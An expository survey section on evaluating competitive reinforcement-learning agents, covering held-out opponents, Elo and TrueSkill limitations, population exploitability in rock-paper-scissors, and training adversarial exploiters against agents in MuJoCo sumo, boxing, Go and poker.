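Results against a single opponent depend heavily on which one is chosen, so a test needs several held-out opponents of different strengths. The main RoboSumo experiment used three, each from its own self-play run, and they differed in body as well as skill. Differences between opponents can also be mistaken for differences between agents. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, Kim, Liu and colleagues compared their method with their own implementation of the 2017 method. When the opponents' starting policies came from outside the range used in training, the new method's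 score fell from 13.8 to 11.1, while the older method's rose from 6.1 to 7.6. The new opponents may have been easier for the older method, which probably didn't become better at adapting to unfamiliar opponents. Testing a frozen copy and an oracle for each opponent would show whether the new opponents were easier.

Even with all these controls, an agent may improve without learning anything specific to the target. Fifty extra episodes of sumo per round also give it general practice. And because the scripted opponents improved much as the training opponents did, a meta-learner could have learned an update that works against almost any improving sumo player. A simple check is to let one copy of the agent adapt to the target and another adapt, with the same budget, to a different opponent of similar strength, then test both against the target. Only the difference between their results reflects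 what the agent learned about the target.

### Speed and final level

Some agents learn quickly and then stop improving, while others start slowly and go further. In RoboSumo, meta-updates were better at 3 episodes a round, but continued PPO training made better use of large amounts of experience. A single fit score would favour one or the other depending on how many episodes are allowed. It is more informative to plot fit against the number of episodes, or at least to report both the final fit and how many episodes the agent needed to get halfway to it.

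If the opponent's policy is fixed, the final level is the fit at which the curve flattens out. If the opponent is also learning, the curve may never flatten out, and a falling curve can mean that the agent is improving more slowly than its opponent. Freezing the opponent at one version while the agent continues to learn shows whether the agent is still improving.

Total reward over a match is another measure, and it can rank agents differently from both speed and final level. In rock-paper-scissors against an opponent that was also learning, several of the methods that Kim, Liu and colleagues tested won early by playing the obvious counter. The opponent then moved towards playing all three moves equally often, and the methods' advantage shrank. The researchers' own method lost slightly in the first two rounds, so a test that stopped there would have ranked it below the others, but it earned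 much more later.

### Adapting from recorded games

Sometimes an agent can't play against the target before the test and must prepare using the simulator and a set of the target's past games. Wu and colleagues call this offline policy adaptation.

Training against an imitation of the target, as Shen and How do, can fail badly because the imitation is reliable only in situations the recordings cover. Wu and colleagues show this in a small maze race, where the recordings always show the opponent heading for the same distant exit. An agent trained against an imitation of this opponent collects a prize of 16 every time in training. But the real opponent reacts to the agent by going to a nearer exit, and the agent ends up with −4. A cautious agent would have taken a safe prize of 1, which is also the most the oracle could get.

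Their solution is to prepare for the worst opponent that is consistent with the recordings. If $C_D$ is the set of opponent policies that behave exactly like the target in every recorded situation, the agent looks for

$$\max_\pi\min_{\mu\in C_D}u(\pi,\mu)$$

The agent can exploit any habit that appears in the recordings, but elsewhere it has to assume that the opponent plays as well as possible. In a second version of the maze, the recordings show the opponent ignoring the agent's run for the prize of 16. An agent trained with this method takes that prize, while one trained by self-play still takes the prize of 1.

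In practice, the researchers train the agent and the imitation against each other and penalise the imitation when it departs from the recordings. They call this constrained self-play. They also prove a limit on how much the approximation can cost, but it is very loose in long games. If the imitation differs from the target by at most $\delta$ in recorded situations (measured by KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions), the worst-case loss is at most

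$$R_M\sqrt{2\delta}\left(1+\frac{2\gamma\delta}{(1-\gamma)^2}\right)$$

where $R_M$ is the largest possible return and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. With the value of 0.99 that they used in MuJoCo, a difference of just 0.01 gives a limit of about 28 times $R_M$, which guarantees nothing. The evidence that the method works in physical contests is therefore experimental.

That evidence comes from the MuJoCo game You Shall Not Pass. A runner had five recorded games of each of four blockers and trained for 40 million simulated steps. The table shows how often it then beat the real blockers.

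| Training method | Blocker 1 | Blocker 2 | Blocker 3 | Blocker 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play, no recordings | 54% | 59% | 52% | 60% |
| Plain imitation | 65% | 46% | 71% | 72% |
| Constrained self-play | 72% | 65% | 85% | 88% |

Constrained self-play beat ordinary self-play by 6 to 33 percentage points, depending on the blocker. The four blockers differed only in their random training seed, which is a good argument for testing more than one. Against the second blocker, plain imitation did worse than using no recordings. The results have wide margins, up to ±20 points for self-play against the first blocker. There is also no oracle for this game, so it isn't clear how much of the possible gain the runner achieved.

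Offline tests also have to exclude the imitation opponent from scoring. In Google Football, a simulated football game, Wu and colleagues compared each agent's results against the imitation it trained on with its results against the real team. Agents trained on a plain imitation did much worse against the real team, so their training results overstated their fit. Agents trained by constrained self-play did slightly better against the real team on average, because their training opponent had learned to cover weaknesses that the real team still had.

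The "worst case" in this method is milder than the one in the definition of exploitability because it covers only opponents who match the recordings. An opponent who wants to beat the runner has no reason to match them. In one example, the recorded blocker always guarded the upper side of the field, and the runner learned to go around the lower side. The runner had some protection against a change of tactics, since the imitation of the blocker learned to defend the lower side during training. But the published win rates are all against the blockers in the recordings, so they measure only the runner's fit to those opponents.

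## What scores against one opponent or a fixed pool leave out

An agent that beats the opponent it prepared for may still do badly against others. It may have learned habits that work only on the opponent it trained with. The contest may be non-transitive, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A, in which case an agent can beat a strong opponent and still lose to players that opponent beats. Or the opponent may be so weak that almost any agent would beat it.

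### Swapping training partners

Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, describe a simple test for habits that depend on a training partner. They trained two agents together and repeated the whole experiment several times, changing only the random seed. They then played the first agent from every run with the second agent from every run. The results form a grid called a joint-policy correlation matrix. Its diagonal holds the pairs that trained together, and the other cells hold pairs of strangers. If $\bar D$ is the average return on the diagonal and $\bar O$ the average off it, the average proportional loss is

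$$R_-=\frac{\bar D-\bar O}{\bar D}$$

Their main example was laser tag in a small grid world, where an agent earns a point for tagging the other with a beam of light. On the smallest map, pairs that had trained together earned 30.44 points between them per episode, while pairs that had not earned 20.03, or 34.2% less. On the largest map, pairs that had trained together earned 20.15 points and the others earned 5.71, or 71.7% less. All the agents used the same algorithm and had the same amount of training.

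On similar maps, the loss was only 0.3% in a game where the agents collected apples and 2.2% in one where each had to walk to a destination, presumably because neither task requires much coordination. Sumo and boxing are more like laser tag, since each player has to react to the other throughout.

Training against a mixture of opponents reduced the problem. The researchers trained ten levels of policies in parallel, each against a mix of policies from its own level and those below. The loss fell to 5.5% on the smallest map and 15.0% on the largest. Agents from the same run scored about 7% less with each other than before, a small drop compared with the gain when they played with agents they hadn't trained with.

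The test needs changes before it can be used for a zero-sum contest, because each cell adds both players' points together and that total is always zero. A tester can record one side's win rate instead, but then the average loss is uninformative, because the blockers gain whatever the runners lose when partners change. The individual pairings are more useful. Suppose a runner beats its own blocker 70% of the time but wins only 30% against blockers from other runs. If other runners do well against those blockers, the first runner has probably fitted its play to its own blocker.

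### Pools, cycles and ratings

*Ordinal Potential-based Player Rating* (2023) notes that most real games combine general skill with the effect of how two players' styles match up. Researchers differ on how much the matchup matters. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) cites work that found large parts of real games to be "extremely non-transitive". *On the Limitations of Elo* (2022) accepts that cycles occur in video games such as StarCraft II and Dota 2, but argues that transitivity still seems to hold for many players. Results against a weak opponent can't show how much matchups matter in a particular contest, because two agents that both beat it 95% of the time may do very differently against a stronger one.

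A pool of opponents with different styles and strengths gives a fuller picture, especially if the agent didn't train with them. Researchers often summarise the results as an Elo rating. If two players have ratings $R_A$ and $R_B$, the expected score of A, counting a draw as half a win, is

$$E_A=\frac{1}{1+10^{(R_B-R_A)/400}}$$

After each game, A's rating changes by $K(S_A-E_A)$, where $S_A$ is the actual score and $K$ sets the size of the change.

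This formula assumes that the log-odds of A beating C equal the log-odds of A beating B plus those of B beating C. *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (2018) shows that Elo can reproduce a set of win rates only if their log-odds add up in this way for every three players. Win rates can fail this condition even without a cycle. In an example from *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory*, A beats B 55% of the time, B beats C 52% and A beats C 90%. Ratings that match the first two figures would predict only 57% for the third.

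With a cycle, the ratings also depend on who else is in the pool. Suppose A beats B 70% of the time, B beats C 70% and C beats A 70%. If they play each other equally often, their ratings are equal. Now add an exact copy of B. A has gained an opponent it usually beats and C has gained one it usually loses to, so A's rating settles about 35 points above B's and C's about 35 points below. The ratings now predict that A will beat C 60% of the time, but A loses 70% of those games. Adding near-copies of a player is a known way to manipulate Elo, according to *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory*. Changing the schedule has a similar effect. *Elo Ratings in the Presence of Intransitivity* (2024) proves that ratings still settle in the long run when skill isn't transitive, but that where they settle depends on how often each pair plays.

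*Multiagent Evaluation under Incomplete Information* (2019) states that Elo has no predictive power in games like rock-paper-scissors. As a remedy, *Re-evaluating Evaluation* proposes giving each player several extra numbers that describe its style. A simpler remedy is to publish the full table of results for every pair of players.

TrueSkill, the system used in the RoboSumo tournament, also estimates how uncertain each rating is, but it still describes a player's skill with one number. Chen, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking Robustness and Generalization in Multi-Agent Systems*, chose it for a competition in Neural MMO, a virtual world where 16 teams compete at once. They were concerned that average scores would hide differences in robustness. An agent that scored heavily against weak teams and poorly against strong ones could have nearly the same average as one that did fairly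 well against everybody. TrueSkill uses the order in which teams finish, so an agent gains nothing extra from beating a weak team by a large margin.

In the same competition, entrants played a fixed pool of built-in teams at up to three levels of difficulty, and those who passed the first level could also play a changing pool of other entrants in weekly tournaments. Some ranked high against the built-in teams at the first two levels but lower against other entrants, which Chen and colleagues took as a sign of overfitting. At the third level, however, the top five entrants had scores similar to those in the final tournament. A strong enough fixed pool can therefore be a reasonable substitute for live opponents, at least for estimating overall performance.

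### The HoloBoxing league

The *HoloBoxing* league of October 2026 is small enough to show what happens when a rating replaces individual results. Six frozen policies controlled identical simulated humanoids, and each pair of policies fought ten bouts, 150 in total. A humanoid scores a point for each hard enough punch to the head or torso. If a humanoid falls and stays down for three seconds, its opponent wins by knockout. Otherwise, the one with more points after 60 seconds wins.

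Four of the six boxers came from the HoloBoxing project. The main one took about seven minutes to train on top of an existing motion controller, and a version trained for longer took 21.4 minutes. The other two were weakened versions of the seven-minute policy, one without its imitation stage and one without the decoder that turns its output into target positions for the body. The two outside boxers were RoboStriker and GGSD, the boxing policy from Rho and colleagues.

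| Boxer | Elo | Wins–losses–draws | Scored punches landed–taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| HoloBoxing, 21.4 minutes | 1669 | 41–3–6 | 327–64 |
| HoloBoxing, 7 minutes | 1541 | 26–17–7 | 76–196 |
| RoboStriker | 1524 | 28–22–0 | 337–29 |
| GGSD | 1476 | 20–25–5 | 69–155 |
| 7 minutes, no decoder | 1428 | 4–22–24 | 3–165 |
| 7 minutes, no imitation | 1362 | 4–34–12 | 0–203 |

The 7-minute policy finished 17 Elo points above RoboStriker, which corresponds to an expected score of about 52% in their bouts. It scored 40%, losing 6–4. This isn't good evidence of a cycle, because two evenly matched boxers would produce a result at least this lopsided about three times in four. The order of the ratings is also uncertain, because the league used $K=16$, so reversing the pair's last bout would have changed the gap between them by 32 points.

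The 7-minute policy ranks where it does largely because of its results against its two weakened versions. It won 13 of those bouts, drew seven and lost none. Against the other three boxers it won 13 and lost 17. A pool without the weakened versions might have ranked the top four differently, but the researchers break down results by opponent only for the 7-minute policy, so the ranking can't be recalculated. The four HoloBoxing entries also share a motion controller, and in the last stage of training each learned to box against a single opponent, a frozen copy of its own earlier policy. If this gave them similar weaknesses, an outside boxer that could exploit one of them would have an advantage against all four.

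A policy can also win without landing a scored punch, as the 7-minute policy did in four bouts. None of its bouts against the other HoloBoxing entries included a fall, so its wins there must have been on points, and all four wins without a scored punch must have come against RoboStriker or GGSD. In its ten bouts with RoboStriker, it landed 4 scored punches and took 85, but RoboStriker fell six times and the 7-minute policy only twice. The version without imitation never landed a scored punch in fifty bouts, yet it won four because its opponents fell.

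RoboStriker and GGSD had trained in different simulators, and the researchers did not tune either of them to the new arena. Some of their falls may therefore come from unfamiliar motors or contact physics rather than from their opponents' actions. Comparing each boxer's fall rate here with its rate in its original simulator would help to separate these causes. Without that comparison, the league partly measures how well a policy copes with a change of simulator. The 7-minute policy and each weakened version were also trained only once, so another seed might have changed the ranking.

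### Testing an agent against its own past

An agent's earlier versions are the easiest pool to assemble. Rho and colleagues tested their final policies against this pool, playing 1,000 games per pairing in each of three training runs. In boxing, the final policy won more than 80% of its games against every earlier version. Four people also played five games each against the sumo agent and won two of the twenty. Rho and colleagues conclude that training improved the policy against the whole pool "rather than overfitting to a particular opponent checkpoint".

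The evidence supports the literal claim, since the final policies were competitive with every earlier version. But the agent had already trained against these opponents. In each training game, the current policy played a version sampled from the same collection of past versions, with extra weight on the most recent. Because all of these opponents came from the same line of training as the policy being tested, an agent could beat them all and still lose to a style that none of them used.

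Rho and colleagues could have run a stronger test with the policies they already had. They trained three policies separately for each game, and playing the final policy of one run against those of the other two would have been a form of the joint-policy correlation test. A policy that did much worse against these unfamiliar opponents than against its own recent versions might well have overfitted to the opponents in its own training run.

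The human players were the only opponents from outside the training pool, and twenty games of sumo are a small sample. Rho and colleagues report two human wins but not the number of draws, so the agent may have won fewer than eighteen games. In their other experiments with people, the players steered the robot by choosing among the skills the agent had learned. If the sumo players did the same, they could try new tactics but not new ways of moving.

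GGSD's boxer met outside opponents in the *HoloBoxing* league, where it came fourth and lost 7–3 to the 7-minute policy. A record of beating earlier versions therefore guarantees little against new opponents. These results don't show that the boxer had overfitted to those versions, because the arena was also unfamiliar.

### Average return and worst loss in the same pool

An average over a pool can hide a disastrous result against one member. Lanctot, Schultz and colleagues (2023), in *Population-based Evaluation in Repeated Rock-Paper-Scissors as a Benchmark for Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, address this by reporting two figures. Their pool has 43 programs, or bots, most of them written for competitions in the early 2000s. A game consists of 1,000 throws, and each throw scores 1, 0 or −1. The population return of an agent is its average score per game against a bot chosen at random:

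$$\text{population return}(\pi)=\frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{\sigma\in P}u(\pi,\sigma)$$

Here $P$ is the set of bots. The within-population exploitability is the most that any one of them wins from the agent:

$$\text{within-population exploitability}(\pi)=\max_{\sigma\in P}\,[-u(\pi,\sigma)]$$

Many of the bots adapt during the 1,000 throws, so the two figures describe a learning rule and not a snapshot of it.

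| Bot | How it plays | Population return | Within-population exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greenberg | Chooses among many predictors of the opponent | 288.2 | 3.6 |
| RussRocker4 | Predicts the next throw with a Markov chain | 172.3 | 529.8 |
| Boom | Follows rules based on statistics of past throws | 169.1 | 27.9 |
| PiBot | Plays a fixed sequence based on the digits of pi | 4.5 | 81.0 |
| RandBot | Plays at random | 0.2 | 1.2 |
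| AntiFlatBot | Exploits one other bot, FlatBot3, as fully as possible | −648.4 | 999.0 |

RussRocker4 has a slightly better average than Boom, but it loses about 530 points a game to one bot in the pool. AntiFlatBot, which was designed to beat a single opponent, FlatBot3, has the lowest average of all 43 bots.

PiBot shows that scores against a fixed pool can understate how exploitable a bot is. It always plays the same sequence, based on the digits of pi, so an opponent that knew the sequence could win all 1,000 throws. No bot in the pool wins more than 81 points from it, because none was written to look for that sequence.

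To measure how much the pool generally misses, Lanctot and colleagues trained exploiters against each bot, using two learning algorithms with four memory lengths each, and kept the best result. These exploiters won an average of 420.3 points, while the most successful bot in the pool won an average of 316.1, or 75.2% as much. For most bots, the share was between 50% and 100%. The true share must be lower wherever a better exploiter exists, and they acknowledge in a later summary that the pool measure generally underestimates exploitability.

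Noise, however, can make measured exploitability too high. A player that throws uniformly at random can't be beaten on average, yet one such player had a measured exploitability of 9.3. The measure takes the largest of 43 noisy averages, which will usually be above zero even if the true values are all zero.

The benchmark also shows that extra adaptation can add more exploitability than return. One agent keeps a separate record for each recent history of play and adjusts its throws accordingly. When it ignored recent history, its population return was 62.7 and its within-population exploitability was 22.0. Using the previous throw raised these to 168.0 and 48.4. Using the last two throws raised the return only to 173.5 but more than doubled the exploitability, to 99.9.

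An agent's average score against a pool looks better if the agent trained on the same pool. When Lanctot and colleagues trained a recurrent network against all 43 bots, it averaged about 220 points a game. When they trained it against 33 and tested it on the other 10, it averaged between 120 and 130 across 50 different splits. Nearly half of the original score depended on training against the test opponents. The same caution applies to their best learning agent, which scored 258.0 with an exploitability of 11.0. It trained against the 43 bots and a copy of itself, and was not tested on held-out opponents.

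Both measures apply to the boxing league if a win scores 1, a loss −1 and a draw 0. The 7-minute policy averages 0.18 a bout overall and −0.6 against its toughest opponent, the longer version of itself. RoboStriker averages 0.12 overall and also does worst against the longer version. That version lost only three bouts in the whole league, two of them to the 7-minute policy, so RoboStriker beat it at most once and averages −0.8 or lower against it.

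The longer version beat every other boxer more often than it lost to them. It therefore has no exploitability on this measure, but that result depends on the five opponents it faced. Lanctot and colleagues warn that the measure works only if some member of the pool can exploit an agent's mistakes. The rock-paper-scissors pool had dozens of independent programmers looking for such mistakes, while the boxing league had two outside policies, neither trained to beat the longer version.

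## Training an exploiter to estimate the worst case

A pool can reveal only the weaknesses that its members exploit. A tester can look for other weaknesses by training an exploiter against a frozen copy of the agent, but the result depends on how well the exploiter learns.

### The procedure

A typical test has six steps:

1. Freeze the agent under test, so that it plays every game with the same policy.
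2. Make the frozen agent part of the simulator, so that the exploiter is the only learner.
3. Reward the exploiter when the agent loses.
4. Train several exploiters with different random seeds and settings.
5. Let each exploiter play some games and choose the one that does best.
6. Score the chosen exploiter on fresh games.

Step 2 can be stated exactly. Suppose the simulator moves from state $s$ to state $s'$ with probability $P(s'\mid s,a,b)$ when the agent takes action $a$ and the exploiter takes action $b$. If the agent plays policy $\pi$, the exploiter faces an environment with the transition rule

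$$P_\pi(s'\mid s,b)=\sum_a \pi(a\mid s)\,P(s'\mid s,a,b)$$

with an integral in place of the sum if the actions are torques. The exploiter doesn't need to know any of these probabilities because it can learn by playing. If the agent has a memory, however, $s$ has to include the contents of that memory. An exploiter can't see them and may need a memory of its own to keep track of what the agent is doing. Ten of the eleven agents that Gleave and colleagues attacked were recurrent networks, so this is a common situation.

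The fresh games in step 6 guard against luck in step 5. Suppose ten exploiters each have a true win rate of 50% and play 100 games. The best of the ten will win about 58 on average, just by chance. Reporting that figure would overstate the exploiter's strength, but a new set of games would give a win rate of about 50%.

### Why the result is a lower bound

The estimate falls short of true exploitability by $u(\pi,\hat\sigma)-\min_\sigma u(\pi,\sigma)$, where $\hat\sigma$ is the strongest exploiter found. This gap is never negative, and the test doesn't measure its size.

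A successful exploiter proves that the agent has a weakness, but failing to train one does not prove that the agent is safe. Suppose a win scores 1 and a loss −1 in a symmetric contest without draws. If an exploiter wins 80% of its games against one agent, that agent's exploitability is at least 0.6. If the best exploiter found for a second agent wins only 60%, that agent's exploitability is at least 0.2, but it could still be more exploitable than the first.

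An exploiter that wins 860 of 1,000 test games almost certainly has a true win rate above 80%. Playing another 10,000 games would make that estimate more precise, but it wouldn't show whether training missed a stronger exploiter.

In chess, Timbers and colleagues trained an exploiter against their own version of AlphaZero, a program that learns board games by self-play. The exploiter combined a neural network with tree search, which looks ahead through possible moves. It learned to beat the AlphaZero agent as it stood after 50,000 training batches, but not after 100,000 or more. This failure doesn't show that further training made the agent robust, because the agent's policy network couldn't beat the weakest level of the chess engine Stockfish, and even with search the agent couldn't beat any level above 5.

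The researchers think the exploiter never won, so it had no reward to learn from. Additional runs gave similar results, so repeating a search with the same algorithm doesn't rule out this kind of failure. A simple safeguard is to also play the agent against every strong opponent already available and report the worst result from any source.

### Exploiters in MuJoCo

Gleave and colleagues trained the best-known exploiters in physical contests. They attacked agents that other researchers had trained by self-play against random past versions of their opponents, for 680 million to 1,360 million steps. Each exploiter trained for 20 million steps, or 1.5% to 3% as many. It learned with PPO, received a positive reward for a win and a negative one for a loss or tie, and had no access to the agent's weights. For each agent, the researchers trained five exploiters with different seeds, kept the best,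 and played 1,000 games per pairing.

| Game | Agents attacked | Result of the best exploiter | Comparison with ordinary opponents |
|---|---|---|---|
| You Shall Not Pass | 1 runner | Won 86% | The ordinary blocker won 47% |
| Kick and Defend | 3 kickers | Beat most kickers more often than ordinary goalkeepers did | Better against most kickers |
| Sumo, humanoids | 3 wrestlers | First agent fell in 88% of games; exploiters won 62% and 45% against the others | Worse against the second and third agents |
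| Sumo, Ants | 4 wrestlers | Did poorly | Worse |

In You Shall Not Pass, the runner and its usual blocker were not in equilibrium, because the blocker's side could gain at least 39 percentage points by switching to another policy. This follows even though the value of the game is unknown.

In humanoid sumo, the highest lower bounds on the exploitability of the second and third agents came from ordinary opponents rather than from exploiters trained against them. The exploiters were therefore not best responses, since a best response would do at least as well as any existing opponent. Reporting only the exploiters' results would have made these two agents look less exploitable than the available evidence showed.

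Gleave and colleagues suggest that the Ants were harder to exploit because an opponent controls less of what an Ant observes. Fifteen of the numbers an Ant observes describe the position of its opponent's joints, compared with 24 for a humanoid. The difference could also come from the Ant's four legs, which probably make it harder to topple. The training settings may also have suited the Ants less well, because the researchers had tuned them on humanoid sumo and Kick and Defend.

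To find out how the blocking exploiter won, the researchers hid it from the runner by replacing the exploiter's position in the runner's observations with a fixed, typical starting position.

| | Runner sees the blocker | Runner can't see the blocker |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary blocker wins | 47% | 78% |
| Exploiter wins | 86% | 1% |

The exploiter relied almost entirely on what the runner saw. The two runners also have no fixed ranking, because the one that can see does better against an ordinary blocker and far worse against the exploiter. Gleave and colleagues took this as a reason to be cautious about self-play methods that assume results are transitive, even in sports where the better player normally seems to win.

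The exploiter's strange posture doesn't fully explain its wins. The researchers recorded the activity inside the agents' networks during ordinary games and measured how unusual it became against other opponents. The exploiter produced the most unusual activity, but an opponent that moved at random produced activity that was nearly as unusual, and such opponents almost never won in You Shall Not Pass. So the runner could cope with most unfamiliar behaviour, but the exploiter had found particular positions that the runner couldn't handle.

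### Retraining against an exploiter

An obvious remedy is to train the agent against the exploiter that beats it. Gleave and colleagues did this with two versions of the runner. One trained against the exploiter alone, and the other against either the exploiter or the ordinary blocker, chosen at random for each game. The original exploiter's win rate fell from nearly 90% to around 10% against both versions.

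Retraining made the runner safer against one opponent but weaker against the ordinary blocker, which the first retrained version could no longer play well against. The second version did better, but the ordinary blocker still won 57% of games against it, about 10 points more than before retraining.

The researchers then trained a new exploiter against each retrained runner. The new exploiters won at least as often as the original had, but they did so by lying on the ground and tripping the runner, whereas the original had made it fall without touching it. Gleave and colleagues concluded that retraining seems to protect against opponents that win by confusing an agent, and that more rounds of it might protect against a wider range of opponents. They tested only one round, on one runner in one game, so it isn't clear whether exploiters would eventually stop winning.

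The experiment shows why a tester has to train a new exploiter whenever the agent changes. If the researchers had tested the retrained runners against only the old exploiter, a win rate of 10% would have looked like a success. In a simple game that Martin and Sandholm use as an example, the agent picks a number $x$, its opponent picks a number $y$, and the agent earns $xy$. Suppose both numbers must be between −1 and 1. If the agent picks 0.5, the best response is −1, which wins 0.5. If the agent then switches to −0.5, the old exploiter loses 0.5, and the agent appears safe. But it is as exploitable as before, because an opponent that picks 1 now wins 0.5. For the same reason, an agent's policies before and after adaptation each need their own exploiters.

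A later paper, *Imitating Opponent to Win* (Bui, Mai and Nguyen, 2022), reports better results from retraining in the same MuJoCo games. Its method trains a third network, alongside the exploiter, to imitate the agent under test. The exploiter uses the imitator's output to predict what the agent will do in situations the two have rarely reached together. The method also trains the imitator to be a harder opponent than the real agent, so that the exploiter has to improve further. The paper reports that its exploiters win or tie significantly more often than those of earlier methods, and that agents retrained against them become substantially more resilient to exploiters from several algorithms.

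Gleave and colleagues counted only the exploiter's wins, so a rate that includes ties is not comparable with theirs. Resilience to several algorithms is strong evidence only if each algorithm trains a new exploiter against the retrained agent, because the runners in Gleave and colleagues' study were also resilient to the exploiter they had trained against.

#### Repeated retraining in a fighting game

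League training applies the same idea on a much larger scale. It keeps training exploiters against the main agents and adds them to the main agents' pool of opponents. Ding (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, compared league training with other methods in Street Fighter, a video game rather than a physics simulator, with both players controlling Ryu. The agents see the screen and choose from a list of moves, some of which trigger a whole special attack.

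Ding froze the highest-rated agents from each method and used PPO to train exploiters against them until the exploiters stopped improving. The table gives separate results for agents on the left and right of the screen. The exploiters' win rates are averages over three seeds.

| Agent's training | Steps, millions (left / right) | Elo (left / right) | Exploiter's win rate (left / right) |
|---|---|---|---|
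| Against the computer player only | – | – | 99% ± 2 / 99% ± 1 |
| Two agents learning together | 46 / 46 | 1082 / 1164 | 96% ± 3 / 91% ± 3 |
| The same, with one learning more slowly | 51 / 46 | 1080 / 919 | 96% ± 2 / 90% ± 5 |
| Fictitious self-play | 262 / 244 | 1079 / 1150 | 100% ± 0 / 95% ± 1 |
| PSRO (past versions weighted by their equilibrium) | 176 / 161 | 1262 / 1517 | 97% ± 2 / 88% ± 5 |
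| League training | 647 / 630 | 1682 / 1503 | 94% ± 5 / 94% ± 0 |

The left-hand league agent is rated 518 points above the right-hand agent from the second row, which implies an expected score of about 95% against it. Yet exploiters beat both agents more than 90% of the time. The exploiters did best overall against the agents that had only played the computer, so Ding concludes that two-player training can make policies more robust. The improvement is small, and on the left side most of the differences are no larger than the margins. People also found ways to win consistently, such as crouching in defence and kicking low at the right moment.

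Ding uses "exploitability" to mean the exploiter's win rate. On that scale, an unexploitable agent in a symmetric game without draws would score 0.5 rather than 0. If wins are scored as 1 and losses as −1, the table's lowest win rate, 88%, corresponds to an exploitability of at least 0.76.

#### A weakness in a Go program

Timbers and colleagues' exploiter had more success in Go than in chess. Their Go agent won every game against two established programs, Pachi and GNU Go, even without search. The exploiter still learned to beat this agent no matter how much search it used, but finding the weakness took longer when the agent searched more.

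The exploiter kept playing until the board was almost full. Both sides then passed and the exploiter won, even though the agent had predicted its own victory until the end. Human players would have removed the exploiter's dead stones and counted the game as a win for the agent, but most computer versions of Go leave those stones on the board.

The researchers' best guess is that the agent had met such boards only at the very start of its training and had since forgotten how they turn out. The runner that trained against one exploiter forgot in a similar way, so an agent being retrained should keep playing its old opponents as well as the new one. The exploiter's wins also depended on a scoring rule, so in physical contests too, a tester should watch the winning games and report whether the exploiter would still win after a reasonable change to the rules. Timbers and colleagues didn't retrain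 the Go agent, so their experiment can't show whether retraining would have removed the weakness or replaced it with another.

### Checking exploiters against exact answers

Exploiters are easiest to trust if they succeed in games where the right answer is known. Timbers and colleagues computed the exact NashConv of some weak policies in two small games, Leduc poker and Liar's Dice, and measured how much of it their learned exploiters found. Exploiters that used a neural network found 94% against random play in Liar's Dice and 86% in Leduc poker. Against a policy trained by reinforcement learning, they found 97% in Liar's Dice and 93% in Leduc poker. A version that stored its estimates in a table found more against random play, 97% in Liar's Dice and nearly 100% in Leduc poker. So even in a tiny game, exploiters missed up to a seventh of the exploitability because of neural network approximation.

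They also tested three simple policies in no-limit Texas hold'em with a restricted set of bets. Exact best responses are normally infeasible to compute in a game this large, but these policies are simple enough that the best responses to them can be worked out by hand. For comparison, the table includes local best response, a method that looks a short way ahead and uses a hand-written poker rule.

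| Policy tested | Share found by learned exploiter | Share found by local best response |
|---|---|---|
| Always folds | 100% | 99.7% |
| Always calls | 69% | 99.1% |
| Plays at random | 98.9% | 64.6% |

Each method missed about a third of the exploitability of one policy, a different one for each method. Local best response did well against the player who always calls because it assumes that the opponent will call. Running both methods and keeping the better result would have found at least 98.9% of the exploitability in every case, which is a strong argument for using more than one kind of exploiter.

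Timbers and colleagues also note that in earlier results, local best response sometimes won more when it could only fold or call than when it could also bet, although the larger set of actions includes the smaller one. In theory, extra options never make a best response weaker, but they can make a good response harder to find. This problem may also arise in humanoid boxing, where an exploiter with direct control of its joints may use all its training just learning to stand. Testing it alongside one that acts through RoboStriker's decoder would give a better lower bound on exploitability than either alone.

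Card games don't involve the long sequences of movement that make physical contests hard to learn. In *Data-Augmented Game Starts for Accelerating Self-Play Exploration in Imperfect Information Games*, Lanier, Monette and colleagues (2026) added such sequences to two card games while still allowing exact calculation. The games were Kuhn poker, which uses three cards, and a four-card version of Goofspiel, a bidding game. To make a move in the card game, a player must walk across a grid to the square that represents it. A player who isn't on one of these squares when time runs out forfeits and gets a worse result than any ordinary loss. In the harder versions, the squares are 10 or 20 steps away and the time limit allows exactly that many steps, so one wrong step means a forfeit.

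The players can't see or affect each other while they walk. A tester can therefore take any policy, calculate the probability that it ends on each square, and treat these probabilities as a strategy for the original card game. The exact exploitability of that strategy is quick to compute.

Lanier and colleagues used these games to compare training methods and didn't test learned exploiters, but the games would suit such a test well. A tester could freeze a policy, compute its exact exploitability, train an exploiter against it, and measure what share of that exploitability the exploiter finds as the walking distance grows. The researchers' results suggest that the share could fall sharply. In Goofspiel with 20 steps, standard self-play learned nothing useful within 16 million steps. An exploiter that failed in the same way would forfeit every game, so even a very weak agent would appear unbeatable.

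Such a test would show whether an exploiter can cope with a long delay before any reward, but not whether it can keep its balance, tackle an opponent or use contact forces, because the walkers never meet.

### What the exploiter budget should include

An exploitability estimate means little unless the reader knows how hard the tester searched for weaknesses, and the number of training steps is only part of that effort.

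#### Settings and algorithms

*Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence about training settings. It studies MuJoCo robots that walk, hop or run alone. The attackers are networks that slightly alter what the robot observes, not opponents with bodies of their own. But like exploiters, they learn to make a fixed policy fail, and a tester faces the same problem of choosing training settings.

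For one type of attacker, the researchers tried 432 combinations of settings against robots trained by six methods. They listed the strongest 5% of combinations against each robot and found little overlap among the six lists. Settings that produced a strong attacker against one robot often produced a weak one against another.

The choice of algorithm also affected the estimate. One two-legged walker earned about 5,780 points without interference. The strongest attackers of one type reduced this only to about 4,700, but those of another type reduced it to about 1,620. Tested against only the first type, this walker would have ranked as the most robust of the six by a wide margin. When the researchers used each walker's worst result across all three types, a different walker ranked first.

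Ding recommends using one exploiter with the same settings for every agent, to make the comparison fair. The results of Andam and colleagues suggest that this could favour whichever agent those settings work least well against. A fairer rule would be to search the same range of settings, with the same number of runs, against each agent and keep the strongest exploiter found for each.

The search may not need to cover every combination. Andam and colleagues tried random samples of 7, 14, 28 and 56 combinations against one kind of robot. None produced a stronger attacker than the full grid, but the larger samples came closer.

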